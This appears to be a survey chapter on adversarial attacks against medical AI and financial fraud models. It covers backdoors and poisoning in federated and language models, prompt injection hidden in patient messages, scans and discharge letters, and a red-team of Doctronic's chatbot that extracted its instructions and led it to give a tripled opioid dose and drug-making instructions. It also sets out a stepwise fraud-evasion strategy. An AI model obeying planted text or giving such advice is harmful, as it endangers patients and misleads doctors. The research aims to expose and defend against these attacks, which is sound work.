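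Anyone who can edit files in the archive can also make cruder attacks, such as swapping two patients' scans. An invisible alteration has an advantage only if the attacker needs the record to look normal. A radiologist who reads the altered scan independently may still reach the right diagnosis, because it looks the same to the human eye. The danger is greater when the software works alone or decides which scans a doctor sees first. Attackers can also alter scans to deceive the doctor, and experiments have tested how often radiologists notice.

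Finlayson's group proposed that scanners store a *hash* of each image, a short code calculated from the file. If anyone changes even one pixel, the new file's code will almost certainly not match the stored one. This would expose tampering done after the scan, but not a patch on the lens or a false diagnosis in the patient's record.

### Training one model across several hospitals

Hospitals that can't pool their patients' records may use *federated learning* instead. Each hospital trains a copy of a shared model on its own data and sends only the updated parameters to a central server. The server combines the updates, usually by averaging them, and returns the new model to every hospital. The records stay at each hospital, but each participant can influence the model that all of them use.

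In *Secure yet fragile*, Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026), a team led from Florida Atlantic University, tested how well such models withstand attack. They simulated five hospitals training a model over 50 rounds. The model was a version of CLIP, a general-purpose system that links images to text. The team left its image-reading part unchanged and trained only the final part, which chooses a diagnosis. The images came from three public benchmark sets covering organs in CT scans, bowel tissue and kidney cells. The attacker had full access to the model at one hospital but could not interfere with the central server.

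With simple averaging, changes too small to be visible by the team's measure cut accuracy from 90% to 77% on the organ images, from 85% to 38% on bowel tissue and from 59% to 4% on kidney cells. Changes five times as large cut accuracy to 49%, 12% and zero, but were visible by the same measure. Three other ways of combining the hospitals' work did worse. On the organ images, for example, the smaller changes left accuracy below 6% for all three.

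Fime and colleagues say that changes made at one hospital spread through the averaging process and damage the shared model. The accuracy figures are weak evidence for this because they measure how a trained model performs on altered images, and the team attributes the failures to the image-reading part, which federated training never changed. The study also has no comparable model trained in one place, so it cannot show that federated learning made the problem worse. A simpler risk remains because every participating hospital holds a copy of the model, and an attacker at the least secure one could study it to develop white-box attacks to use at the others.

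A separate test of backdoors is better evidence that one hospital can corrupt a shared model. With simple averaging, the trigger worked on 71% of organ images and on nearly all images in the other two sets. But accuracy on ordinary images fell to 33%, 19% and 32% in the three sets, which any routine check would reveal. The trigger's success rates may also overstate the attack's success, because a broken model that gave the attacker's chosen answer to every image would score 100%.

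A less dramatic but more worrying result came from FedProx, a method that stops each hospital's version of the model from drifting far from the shared one. Accuracy on bowel tissue stayed at about 76%, roughly what it was before the attack, but the trigger still worked in 51% to 56% of attempts. A hospital that checked only average accuracy would have had no reason to suspect an attack.

Retraining the whole model on the organ images reduced the weakness for three of the four methods, which kept between 89% and 96% accuracy under the weaker attack. The fourth, simple averaging, had only about 5% accuracy. Full retraining took about four times as long, and the team preferred not to use it because it can erase general abilities that CLIP learned earlier.

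Ahmed Imteaj, one of the researchers, said that "privacy alone does not make these systems secure or reliable" in the university's announcement of the study, *Secure Yet Fragile* (Nussbaum, 2026). The experiments support this, but they used simulated hospitals and benchmark images and do not show how often an attack on a real network would succeed.

### Medical misinformation in a language model's training data

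Developers collect much of the text used to train language models from the web, so an attacker may be able to poison a model without access to a hospital. Alber, Yang and colleagues tested how such poisoning affects medical advice in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025).

Researchers worked with the Pile, a widely used collection of training text that includes medical research. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that the team generated 150,000 false medical articles within 24 hours. In one experiment they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes, with vaccine misinformation. This replaced 0.001% of the total and took 2,000 articles of about 500 tokens each. Harmful content in the model's answers rose by 4.8%.

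The poisoned model gave harmful advice only somewhat more often than an unpoisoned one, but that could still matter if large numbers of patients used it. The attack did not require a secret trigger, so an ordinary question about vaccines could produce a harmful answer.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (2025), a review of the field, reports that the poisoned models scored as well as before on common language benchmarks. A benchmark can detect false information in a model only if its questions cover that information, and an attacker can choose a narrow subject that few questions cover.

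The researchers also showed how the articles might get into a training set. NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where the team works, describes a fabricated study with the false finding that surgeons can safely open a patient's skull without anaesthesia. An attacker could hide such text in a web page's code, where visitors would not see it but a program collecting training data might. However, the researchers put their articles directly into the dataset, so they did not measure how many would get past a developer's filters.

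As a defence, Alber's team proposed checking the model's output instead of trying to clean all its training data. Their method uses a *knowledge graph*, a database of medical concepts and the established relationships between them, such as which drug treats which disease. A program compares the medical claims in an answer with the graph and flags any that the graph doesn't support. The method works with any language model and runs on ordinary computers.

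In a simulation, the screen caught 91.9% of harmful outputs. About four in five of its warnings were correct, but that proportion would fall if harmful outputs were rarer in practice than in the simulation. The graph must also be correct and up to date, or the screen could flag a sound new treatment as an unsupported claim.

### Whether a few hundred samples are enough

Abtahi and colleagues' 2026 paper, which calls for compulsory testing, takes a broader view of poisoning. It combines 41 security studies from 2019 to 2025 with eight invented scenarios. The authors rated their confidence in each scenario and estimated how long an attack would go undetected:

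| System under attack | What the attacker corrupts | Estimated time to detection | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia detector | Images entering through the hospital archive | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Clinical language model | Feedback used to adjust its answers | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Operating-room scheduler | Feedback on its schedules | 3–6 months | Medium |
| Federated cancer classifier | Updates from one hospital | Over a year | Medium |
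| AI note-taker and the models trained on its notes | Records of staged patient visits | Over a year, or never | Low |
| Organ allocation | Records of past transplants | 3–5 years | Low |
| Intensive-care triage | Records from past crises | Over a year | Low |
| Commercial model sold to many hospitals | The supplier's training data | Over a year | Medium |

None of the scenarios received a high rating, which the authors reserved for those directly supported by experiments relevant to health care. The detection times are expert judgements and vary within the paper. The summary gives 6 to 12 months as common, while the conclusion gives 12 to 24 months or more. Nobody has measured the delay in a real attack. It would presumably depend on how often a hospital compares its software's results with later diagnoses, and whether it does so separately for different groups of patients.

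The paper's most striking claim is that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can be enough however large the dataset is, with success rates usually of at least 60%. Its opening example is a lung-cancer model trained on a million images, of which an insider has poisoned 250:

250 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.00025 = 0.025%

If the claim is right, adding another nine million clean images would give little protection, even though the poisoned share would fall to 0.0025%.

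Abtahi's source for the general claim is a study of language models by Souly and colleagues, *Poisoning attacks on LLMs require a near-constant number of poison samples* (2025). According to the AI company Anthropic's account of the work, each poisoned document began with a passage of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The model learned to produce gibberish when the phrase appeared, which is a much simpler behaviour than missing one type of tumour in one group of patients.

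For medical images, the paper relies mainly on two studies of neural networks in general, from 2018 and 2019. It lists the test data as mostly standard image collections, with some medical ones. The Florida experiments don't settle the matter, because they did not vary dataset size while keeping the number of poisoned images fixed.

Abtahi and colleagues attribute the effect to repetition. Training usually goes through the data three to five times, so 250 poisoned images produce 750 to 1,250 exposures. But each clean image is repeated just as often, so repetition alone does not explain why clean data would not dilute the poison. A rare trigger is a better explanation. If a small white square appears only on poisoned scans, the model cannot learn from clean scans that the square is irrelevant, and adding more clean scans does little to break the association.

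The lung-cancer example is different because the attacker wants the model to fail for a whole group of patients, and clean scans from that group conflict with the poisoned ones. Suppose one image in ten comes from the group and one in a hundred of those shows early cancer. A dataset of a million images would contain 1,000 correctly labelled cancers from the group, and the 250 poisoned images would make up 20% of the relevant examples. In a dataset of ten million, they would make up 2.4%. Larger datasets may therefore help against this attack, even if they don't help against a backdoor with a rare trigger.

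An attacker could avoid the problem by using an artificial mark as the trigger, but would then have to get the same mark onto later patients' scans. That requires access both during training and when the hospital uses the model.

Insiders may also have less influence than the example implies. A radiology technician can add or alter images but may not control the diagnoses used as labels, and would then need a clean-label attack or a colleague's help. The pneumonia scenario also assumes that the model is retrained on the hospital's scans. If a hospital buys a finished model that never learns from its scans, a technician there cannot poison it.

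Poisoned images may also be easier to find within a single hospital's data. Abtahi and colleagues imagine 50 hospitals that each contribute 20,000 images, and one hospital's images include 250 poisoned ones. These make up 0.025% of the combined data but about 1.2% of that hospital's contribution. A review of 500 randomly chosen images from that hospital would include about six poisoned ones, although the reviewers would still have to recognise what was wrong. With federated learning, only the hospital could carry out such a review, because nobody else can see its images.

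The argument about absolute numbers matters less for small datasets. Many specialised medical collections contain 10,000 to 50,000 images, and the same 250 images would be 2.5% of a collection of 10,000. An attack on a collection that size could succeed whether it depends on the number of images or their share of the total.

### The record of incidents

Finlayson's group wrote in 2019 that nobody had found a sophisticated adversarial attack in health care. Seven years later, the scenarios that Abtahi and colleagues describe are still hypothetical. None of the studies discussed here identifies a confirmed, deliberate attack on an AI model that a hospital was using to read scans. Anonymous claims on the web do not count as documented cases. A report of an attack at an NHS trust, for example, would first need a statement from the trust.

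Even a hospital that suspected an attack might find it hard to confirm. Investigators would need the original scan to compare with the file the model read. If they suspected poisoning, they would need a record of who supplied each training image and its label. Abtahi and colleagues note that hospital archives often lack such records.

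## Manipulated medical chatbots and prescribing systems

A few sentences of plain English can be enough to mislead a language model, whereas changing an image classifier's diagnosis usually takes some mathematics and often a copy of the model. Patients also deal more directly with language models, which answer medical questions, summarise hospital letters and, in the US state of Utah, recommend whether to renew a prescription.

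### Why a model obeys text in a record

Suppose a doctor asks an AI assistant to summarise a discharge letter, which a hospital writes when a patient goes home. The software joins the developer's standing instructions (the *system prompt*), the doctor's request and the letter into one sequence of text, and the model predicts what should come next. Special markers separate the parts, but the model reads them as part of the same sequence. In training, it learns to give instructions from the developer and the user more weight than instructions in a document, but this is only a tendency, and well-chosen words in the letter can overcome it.

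Planted instructions are harder to filter out of medical records because the records are full of legitimate instructions. "Stop the blood thinner five days before surgery" is an order from one clinician to another, and a good summary repeats it. A planted instruction to leave out a kidney tumour has the same grammatical form. A filter that deleted every instruction would delete much of the treatment plan. Models that interpret images can also read words in them, so an attacker can also plant instructions in a scan.

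A model may follow a planted instruction even when its internal activity shows clear signs of that instruction. Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), in *What the model knows but does not say*, used a second model to translate the internal activity of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, into plain language. In 50 discharge letters, they hid text telling Gemma to be reassuring and play down disease. A third model flagged 49 of the 50 cases when given only the translated activity, but only two when given only Gemma's answers.

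### Who could plant the text

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that an attacker using indirect prompt injection only has to place text where the system will read it. Many people can do that in health care. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) notes that hospitals routinely receive scans from outside, sometimes on unprotected discs, and lists criminals, blackmailers, malicious insiders and hostile states as possible attackers.

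| Who plants the text | Where it enters | Whose care it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| A patient | A chat, form or message | Usually their own |
| An outside clinic or imaging centre | A letter, or words inside a scan | The patients it refers |
| The maker of a malicious browser extension | The user's message, on its way to the model | Anyone who installed the extension |
| Someone who can edit a library of guidelines | A document the system looks up before it answers | Every patient whose question leads to that document |
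| A hospital insider | Any record they can edit | The patients in those records |

Planting text in a medical record is most useful to people who can add to the record but cannot change a prescription. An insider who can edit the drug list has little need to manipulate a model into recommending a different drug.

### Simulated consultations

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (*JAMA Network Open*), Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) staged 216 conversations between a simulated patient and one of three small, cheap commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. Each model went through each of 12 scenarios six times, three with an attack and three without.

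Five clinicians sorted the scenarios by how much harm the attacker's advice could do. They rated recommending red ginseng to a patient with diabetes as moderate harm, and recommending the opioid oxycodone for a cough as high. The "extremely high" group included recommending thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy.

In the attacked conversations, a program altered the patient's message at the third of six turns. It added text adapted to the patient's details in the milder scenarios and fabricated studies or guidelines in the most dangerous ones, so the latter attacks combined prompt injection with false evidence. An attack counted as successful if the model gave the unsafe recommendation at the next turn.

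The chatbots gave bad advice in 102 of 108 attacked conversations (94.4%), compared with 4 of 108 without an attack. The bad advice persisted at the sixth turn, after the patient had asked about safety, in 75 of the 108 attacked conversations. All six failed attacks were against Claude 3 Haiku.

The paper reports a success rate of 91.7% for extremely harmful advice, or 33 of 36 conversations. The denominator looks wrong, because the paper lists five scenarios at that level, which with three models and three repeats make 45 conversations. Three of the six failed attacks were Haiku's refusals to recommend thalidomide, and the other three were in opioid scenarios rated "high". The rate for extremely harmful advice should therefore be 42 of 45, or 93.3%, while 33 of 36 belongs to the "high" group. The correction barely changes the result, and a more serious limit is that the 45 conversations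 cover only five medical situations.

The team then tried the thalidomide scenario on three flagship models. The attack worked in all five attempts against GPT-5, all five against Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five against Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of them recommended thalidomide without an attack. The samples are small, and five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 50%.

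In the flagship test, the hypothetical attacker controls code in the patient's browser, such as a malicious extension, that adds hidden instructions to the patient's first message. Such an extension could often rewrite the answer on the screen instead, without manipulating the model. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how models respond to planted text than of how an attacker would reach a patient. Lee and colleagues also tested the models without a clinician to review the advice.

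The developers have since replaced all six models. Medical studies published in 2026 mostly tested older models, and none described here tested the leading commercial models of late 2026. Newer generations show some sign of improvement. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 100 short clips of operations, asking, for example, whether they could see bleeding or a surgical sponge. Text attacks cut the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Pro from 74% to 26%. The accuracy of its successor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell from 80% to 45%, which is better but still far too low for an operating theatre.

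### When a successful attack is harmful

An attack can succeed without doing much damage. In *MPIB*, Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) built a set of 9,697 medical test questions, some containing attacks, and scored the possible harm of each answer from 0 to 4. They counted an attack as successful at 2 or above and as severely harmful at 3 or above. Across 13 open models, a larger share of successful attacks were only moderately harmful when the planted text was in a reference document than when it was in the user's message. Defences that lowered the success rate did not always lower the rate of severe harm, so a hospital that compared defences only by attack success rate could choose the wrong one.

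The absolute rates in this study should be read with caution. Another language model did the scoring, and about 27% of its verdicts on attacks were in an unusable format. The study counts all of these as unsafe in its main figures, which is a cautious choice for a safety test but can make the models look less safe than they are. The indirect attacks also began with the poisoned document already supplied to the model, whereas a real attacker would first have to get the document into the library and have the system select it.

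### Instructions hidden in scans and letters

Clusmann and colleagues tested whether planted instructions could make a model overlook cancer. They used images from 18 patients with confirmed and visually obvious tumours, divided equally among CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photographs and tissue slides. In 594 attacks, they told the model to report that the organ looked healthy. They put the instruction in the text of the request, in the image or in an image shown just before it. Some of the text inside images was so small or so close to the background colour that a person would be unlikely to notice it.

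| Model | Tumours missed without an attack | Tumours missed with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

These attacks required no knowledge of the model's internals, but the attacker still needs a way to alter the image or the request.

Hiding the text weakened the attack on some models. With faint lettering, the share of tumours missed fell from 69% to 14% for Claude 3 Opus and from 58% to 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o and Reka Core did about as badly with hidden text as with obvious text. The team also tried telling the models to behave ethically and having a second copy of the model check the first. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved significantly. The ethical instruction cut successful attacks on it from 64.8% to 27.8%.

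Even without an attack, these general-purpose models missed between 17% and 41% of tumours that a specialist would see at once (first column of the table), so a hospital would have no good reason to let any of them diagnose cancer alone. The results are more relevant to a doctor who pastes a scan into a general chatbot for a quick opinion.

Letters are a more likely target, since language models summarise text well. For one of the letters that Hauke and colleagues altered, the model's answer without the attack named a kidney cancer and the patient's other illnesses. With the planted text, the answer was pleasantly reassuring and mentioned none of them. Two physicians reviewed a sample of the answers and flagged almost none of those with omissions. They were judging the answers, so a doctor who also read the letter could still have noticed what was missing. But people ask for a summary to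 avoid reading the letter.

A second attack in the same study promoted nifedipine, a common blood-pressure drug. Gemma never recommended nifedipine without an attack, but did so in all 50 text cases when the team imitated the special markers that structure a model's input. Its answers listed the drug among other reasonable options and did not mention any instruction. A less technical version worked in 35 of 50 cases, but 30 of the 50 answers revealed the attack by citing an "institutional prescribing note".

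Nifedipine is a legitimate treatment, so most patients would come to little harm from this. But a drug company that shifted a small share of prescriptions towards its own product could earn a lot of money, and no single prescription would look wrong. Reading the model's internal activity did not solve this problem either, as it exposed only 7 of the 50 cases in which the attack had worked every time.

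### False statements in hospital notes

A false statement in a medical record can mislead a model without giving it any instructions. In February 2026, Mahmud Omar and colleagues published a test of this in *The Lancet Digital Health*. They gave 20 models more than 3.4 million queries containing false medical claims from three kinds of text. The first was real hospital discharge notes, and doctors had inserted one false recommendation into each. One altered note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk. The second was health myths from Reddit, and the third was 300 short cases written by physicians, according to *Can Medical AI Lie?*, an announcement from Mount Sinai, the New York hospital system where several of the researchers work.

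Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that the models accepted the false claim in 46.1% of queries based on hospital notes but in only about 8.9% of those based on Reddit. GPT-4o did best, accepting 10.6% of false claims overall, while some small models accepted more than 60%. Models with extra medical training did consistently worse than general ones, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*.

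Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, concludes that the way a claim is written influences these models more than whether it is correct. The wording experiments partly support this. The models were more likely to accept a claim when the text added that a senior clinician had confirmed it, while adding that many people believed it cut acceptance by almost 20 percentage points. The gap between hospital notes and Reddit is weaker evidence, because the two sets contained different claims. Popular myths have often been publicly debunked, and a model may have been trained on the corrections, whereas an invented recommendation about milk would have no corrections to train on.

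The researchers had asked the models to look for misinformation. A model asked only to summarise a note might repeat false claims more often, because it has not been told to check for them. However, a glass of milk is much less dangerous than thalidomide, and the study did not measure whether any patient would have been harmed.

A doctor's mistake would mislead a model in the same way as a planted lie. Checking claims against an independent medical source, such as the knowledge graph that Alber's team used, could catch both.

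### Utah's prescription-renewal pilot

At the start of 2026, Utah became the first US state to let an AI system handle routine prescription renewals. The system comes from Doctronic, a New York company that also runs an online clinic and a public medical chatbot. State and federal law do not normally allow software to do this. Utah waived the requirements, and the US Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

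The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* allows the AI to renew prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only for drugs that are on an approved list of 190 and that a licensed professional has already prescribed. The AI may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances such as opioids. The pilot has three phases, and in the first a licensed practitioner must authorise every renewal.

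On 9 January, the British security company Mindgard began testing Doctronic's public chatbot. Mindgard's report, *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)*, describes how the testers got the chatbot to disclose about sixty pages of its internal instructions and then accept additions to them. The additions were fake announcements attributed to health authorities, some of which do not exist. The chatbot then said that regulators had suspended COVID-19 vaccines. It also tripled the standard starting dose of the opioid OxyContin and gave instructions for making methamphetamine.

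The testers were most concerned about the clinical note, a case summary that the chatbot writes for Doctronic's doctors before they see a patient by video. In the test, the note recommended the tripled dose as though it were standard treatment and did not mention that the patient had supplied the figure. Mindgard argues that a busy doctor might accept the recommendation, particularly since Doctronic advertises that its treatment plans match those of qualified clinicians 99.2% of the time. Doctors are usually available within 10 to 15 minutes of booking, which leaves little time to read the note.

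Mindgard reported the flaws to the company on 23 January. The company's support system closed the case two days later, and closed it again after Mindgard wrote that the problem remained. Mindgard published its findings on 3 March. It sells AI security testing, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results, but it published enough detail for others to judge its work.

Doctronic replied that Mindgard had tested the wrong system. In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot*, co-chief executive Matt Pavelle said that the Utah version identifies the drug from the patient's records, can only renew what a doctor has already prescribed, checks doses against outside databases, and refers the case to a doctor if it detects unusual behaviour. Pavelle argued that a researcher might persuade the chatbot to say it would change a prescription, but that this would not change the code that issues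 prescriptions. He also told Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* that the company excludes controlled substances from all its programmes, regardless of what is written in a note. Adam Oskowitz, the other co-chief executive, added that delay also causes harm, because people die every year without their medicines.

The state largely agreed. About three months into the pilot, which was still in its first phase, the state's AI office said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents and that the safeguards substantially limited the likelihood of harm "to typical users".

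### Which of Mindgard's claims survive

The claim that the public chatbot gave dangerous answers still stands, and Doctronic does not dispute it. Pavelle correctly called this a known property of language models, but that does not make the chatbot suitable for medical advice. The company offers it to patients throughout the United States.

Mindgard's report does not show that anyone could get Utah's system to supply triple doses of OxyContin. The pilot excludes the drug and does not allow dose changes. If ordinary software enforces those limits, as Doctronic says, no prompt can override them. Mindgard never asked for a prescription, and its report says that US doctors cannot prescribe OxyContin without seeing the patient in person.

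Part of the concern about clinical notes remains. Doctronic says a licensed doctor reviews every prescription outside Utah, but a false note might distort that doctor's judgement. Excluding controlled substances removes the worst example but leaves other drugs whose doses matter. Mindgard did not send a false note to a real doctor, so nobody knows how many would have accepted it. A patient can also lie to a doctor without an AI, but a note that makes the lie look like a professional recommendation may be more persuasive.

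Pavelle was only partly right to describe the problem as limited to a single session. Mindgard found that the chatbot forgot the false announcements when a conversation ended, but that Doctronic stored the note and added it to the same user's later conversations as medical history. The false dose therefore carried over even after the user had deleted the original chat. Other users were not affected.

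Whether someone could manipulate the Utah version remains unknown. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, said the company could not prove or disprove that a separate version existed. The state's reassurance covers only typical users, who are not trying to deceive the system. Doctors reviewing the pilot agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI suggested and wanted more information on the other 9%, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*, but these figures measure ordinary accuracy rather than resistance to manipulation.

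Even within the strict limits, the AI has to judge whether a patient should go on taking a drug. A patient who hides a side effect might get a renewal that a doctor would have refused. The same patient could also mislead a doctor, so a fair test would compare the AI with doctors.

In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged Utah's medical licensing board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July the board wanted the pilot halted. Utah instead expanded the programme, which by October also included pilots from Legion, Nolla and August AI, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). Mindgard's findings had been public for seven months by then, but this published security failure did not stop the state from relying on such systems. The state may have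 accepted that the failure concerned a different product.

### Harm to the user and harm to other people

In Mindgard's test, the chatbot was advising the same person who had deceived it. Someone who invents a health authority is unlikely to be misled by its announcements. A user who wants instructions for making a drug could be harmed by following them, but that user is seeking out the danger. This kind of manipulation is a reason to restrict what a chatbot will say, but it is weak evidence that an ordinary patient will receive bad advice.

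A manipulated chatbot can mislead people other than the user who manipulated it. Mindgard suggests that a user could set up a conversation for another member of the household, who would not know about the earlier messages. Stored notes might make this easier, since someone with a few minutes' access to another person's account could add a false dose to that person's medical history. A user may also deceive a doctor with a false note to obtain drugs to sell, although Pavelle doubted there was much of a black market for statins, the cholesterol drugs on Doctronic's list.

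In the experiments with altered messages, scans and letters, the patient has done nothing wrong and has no reason to be suspicious. The attacker can also reach more people, because a false guideline in a hospital's reference library could affect every patient whose doctor asks about the condition it covers, whereas a manipulated conversation affects one account.

For a renewal system like Utah's, the equivalent attack would come from a third party who altered the records or databases the system uses. Neither Mindgard nor the state describes such a test. Doctronic's safeguards are designed to stop a user from persuading the AI to issue a prescription that the records do not support. They would give less protection if the records were false.

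## Evasion of fraud detection, credit scoring and identity checks

Deliberate attackers are still mostly hypothetical in medicine, but people try to get past banks' fraud checks every day because they can make money from it. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center receives almost 3,000 complaints a day, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). FedPayments Improvement's *How technology is driving account takeover industrialization* describes ready-made fraud kits that criminals can buy by subscription, some with technical support.

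A thief also learns quickly whether an attempt worked, because the payment either goes through or fails. The debate about what real attackers do is therefore narrower in finance, where criminals certainly try to beat the checks but may do so without studying the model. Federal Reserve Financial Services' *Transforming fraud detection with generative AI* warns that advanced schemes can imitate normal payments to evade risk-scoring models, but gives no example.

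### How a bank scores a payment

When a customer makes a transfer, the bank receives a few pieces of data, such as the amount, the recipient's account number, the time and the customer's internet connection. These reveal little by themselves, so the fraud system combines them with the customer's history. For example, it calculates how much the customer has sent to that account in the past 30 days and how much the new amount differs from the usual one. A model turns the results into a score between 0 (legitimate) and 1 (fraud), and the bank stops payments that score above a chosen threshold.

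Banks retrain fraud detection models regularly because spending habits change. Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023), in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, show how a thief can exploit this. If a fraudulent payment gets through, the bank labels it legitimate and the model learns from it at the next retraining, so a successful evasion attack also poisons the training data.

### Why payment records differ from images

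An attacker can change every pixel in a photograph slightly and still have a photograph. Financial records are less forgiving. A loan applicant can lie about income but cannot edit a credit bureau's files. Other fields have to agree with one another. The monthly instalment on a loan, for instance, follows from its size L, its monthly interest rate r and its length in months t:

instalment = L × r(1 + r)^t ÷ ((1 + r)^t − 1)

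A $10,000 loan at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of $332. If an attacker changes only the loan amount in the application, to $9,000, the figures no longer match, and a simple check can reject the application before the model scores it.

In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) measured how much these rules matter. They first ignored the rules when attacking a model trained on data from Lending Club, an American online lender, and then discarded the invalid records. Of roughly 27,000 records tested, an average of only 3.7 were valid and changed the model's answer. They then ran an attack that corrected the instalment at every step and altered only the fields a borrower controls. This raised the average to 2,832, so a lender that ran only the first test would have wrongly thought its model nearly immune.

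Online card payments gave the opposite result. An attack that kept the records valid changed 93.7 answers on average, but only 4.3 once the team locked the fields that a card thief could not control. Those fields held most of the information that was most useful to the model. A bank can therefore gain a lot of protection by relying on data that customers cannot edit. Both tests assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the model. They also counted any changed answer, including when the model began to treat an honest record as suspicious, so some of the changes would be useless to a criminal.

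A card thief must also steal enough to make the fraud worthwhile, so getting a €5 payment past the filter achieves little. But the thief has more freedom in one respect than someone who alters a scan. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025), which proposes an attack on card-fraud models, notes that a card thief can design a payment from scratch, without having to preserve an original.

### The Milan experiment

Paladini's team at the Politecnico di Milano used two sets of real transfers from one Italian bank. They used about 470,000 transfers from 2014 and 2015 to build six fraud detection systems, each with a different type of model. The simulated thief trained a substitute model on about 580,000 transfers from 2012 and 2013. Most of the frauds in the data were artificial because the bank's records contained too few real ones.

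The thief has already infected the devices of 30 customers, and can watch their payments and send transfers in their names. The attack goes as follows:

1. The thief studies a customer's habits and designs a transfer with a plausible time and amount.
2. The substitute model scores it. If the score is too high, the thief lowers the amount and tries again, or gives up when the sum is no longer worth stealing.
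3. The thief sends the transfer. If the bank's system flags it, the bank blocks the account and the thief loses that customer.
4. If the transfer succeeds, the thief waits for the bank to retrain its model and then tries larger sums.

The table shows the total stolen from the 30 customers over two months, when the bank retrained every two weeks. Each range covers all six models and three strategies, from cautious to greedy.

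| What the thief knows about the bank's system | Stolen without the countermeasure | Stolen with the countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (black-box) | €41,995 to €349,876 | €0 to €151,665 |
| The features it uses and when it retrains (grey-box) | €50,892 to €388,342 | €0 to €164,229 |
| Everything (white-box) | €213,026 to €1,029,231 | €64,540 to €377,757 |

A thief with partial knowledge of the bank's system had no consistent advantage over one with none. The bank's choice of model mattered more. A greedy thief who knew nothing about the system took €65,107 from a bank that used a random forest, which combines many decision trees, but €349,876 from one whose model drew a single straight boundary between fraud and legitimate payments. When the thief knew nothing about the system, the banks eventually caught the fraud against 54% to 91% of the customers, but often after much of the money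 had gone.

A bank can train its fraud-detection model in advance on invented fraudulent payments that resemble genuine ones. It takes genuine transfers and keeps their times and amounts, which a careful thief would imitate. It then changes details that the thief can't easily copy, such as the recipient and the internet connection. The bank adds the invented frauds that fool the current model to the training data, labelled as fraud.

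This eliminated the losses in some of the black-box and grey-box tests, mostly with XGBoost, a popular method that also combines decision trees. It worked less well for other models. A neural network still lost about €150,000 in two of the three black-box tests, and one system lost 32% more with the countermeasure than without it. The countermeasure was also better at stopping a thief's first transfer than later ones, made after the model had begun to learn from the fraud.

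It also produced between 13% and 83% more false alarms, depending on the model. The systems' false alarm rate was already high, as they typically stopped about 5% of genuine payments, or 500 in every 10,000. An increase in that range would raise the 500 to between about 565 and 915.

Several assumptions favour the thief. Customers in the simulation never notice missing money and phone the bank, so their losses end only when the fraud system flags a payment. The largest black-box theft averaged more than €11,600 per customer, which many people would notice within two months. A complaint would stop the theft and let the bank correct the label before the model learned from it. The thief also trains the substitute model on data from the bank under attack. Paladini and colleagues concede that banks do not share such data, and *FRAUD-RLA* describes the shortage as a serious obstacle to building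 a substitute at all.

The experiment does not show how much of the money came from poisoning, because every simulated bank retrained its model, which left no unchanged model for comparison. Each successful fraud also becomes part of the customer's payment history, which can make a larger transfer look less unusual even to a model that has not changed.

### What a higher pass rate costs

The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 fraudulent payments of €500 each, and the bank recovers nothing. The loss is the number of attempts multiplied by the amount and the share that gets through:

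- At a pass rate of 5%: 1,000 × €500 × 0.05 = €25,000
- At a pass rate of 30%: 1,000 × €500 × 0.30 = €150,000

When the pass rate rises from 5% to 30%, the filter still stops 70% of attempts, but the loss from €500 payments is six times as large. If the criminals had to shrink their payments to reach the higher pass rate, they would gain less, and below about €83 a payment they would be better off with the original €500 payments and 5% pass rate.

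On the same figures, a countermeasure that brought the pass rate back to 5% would save €125,000. If each extra false alarm cost the bank €10 in staff time, 12,500 of them would cancel out the saving, not counting the loss of customers who change banks in frustration.

### Credit scoring

A dishonest loan applicant can attack a credit-scoring model simply by entering a false figure on a form. Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, tested such attacks using nearly 400,000 Lending Club loans. They let the attack change only six details that they thought an applicant could influence: income, debt-to-income ratio, the balance on credit cards and similar accounts, the share of available credit in use, loan purpose and postcode.

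The damage was moderate. Before the attacks, logistic regression, a standard statistical model, ranked a randomly chosen borrower who repaid above one who defaulted 90.4% of the time, where 50% is no better than chance. Attacks that used the model's own gradients reduced this to 86.2%. The number of applicants it predicted would default fell from about 17,200 to 15,900, out of some 62,600. A lender would have approved more bad loans, although the model still worked.

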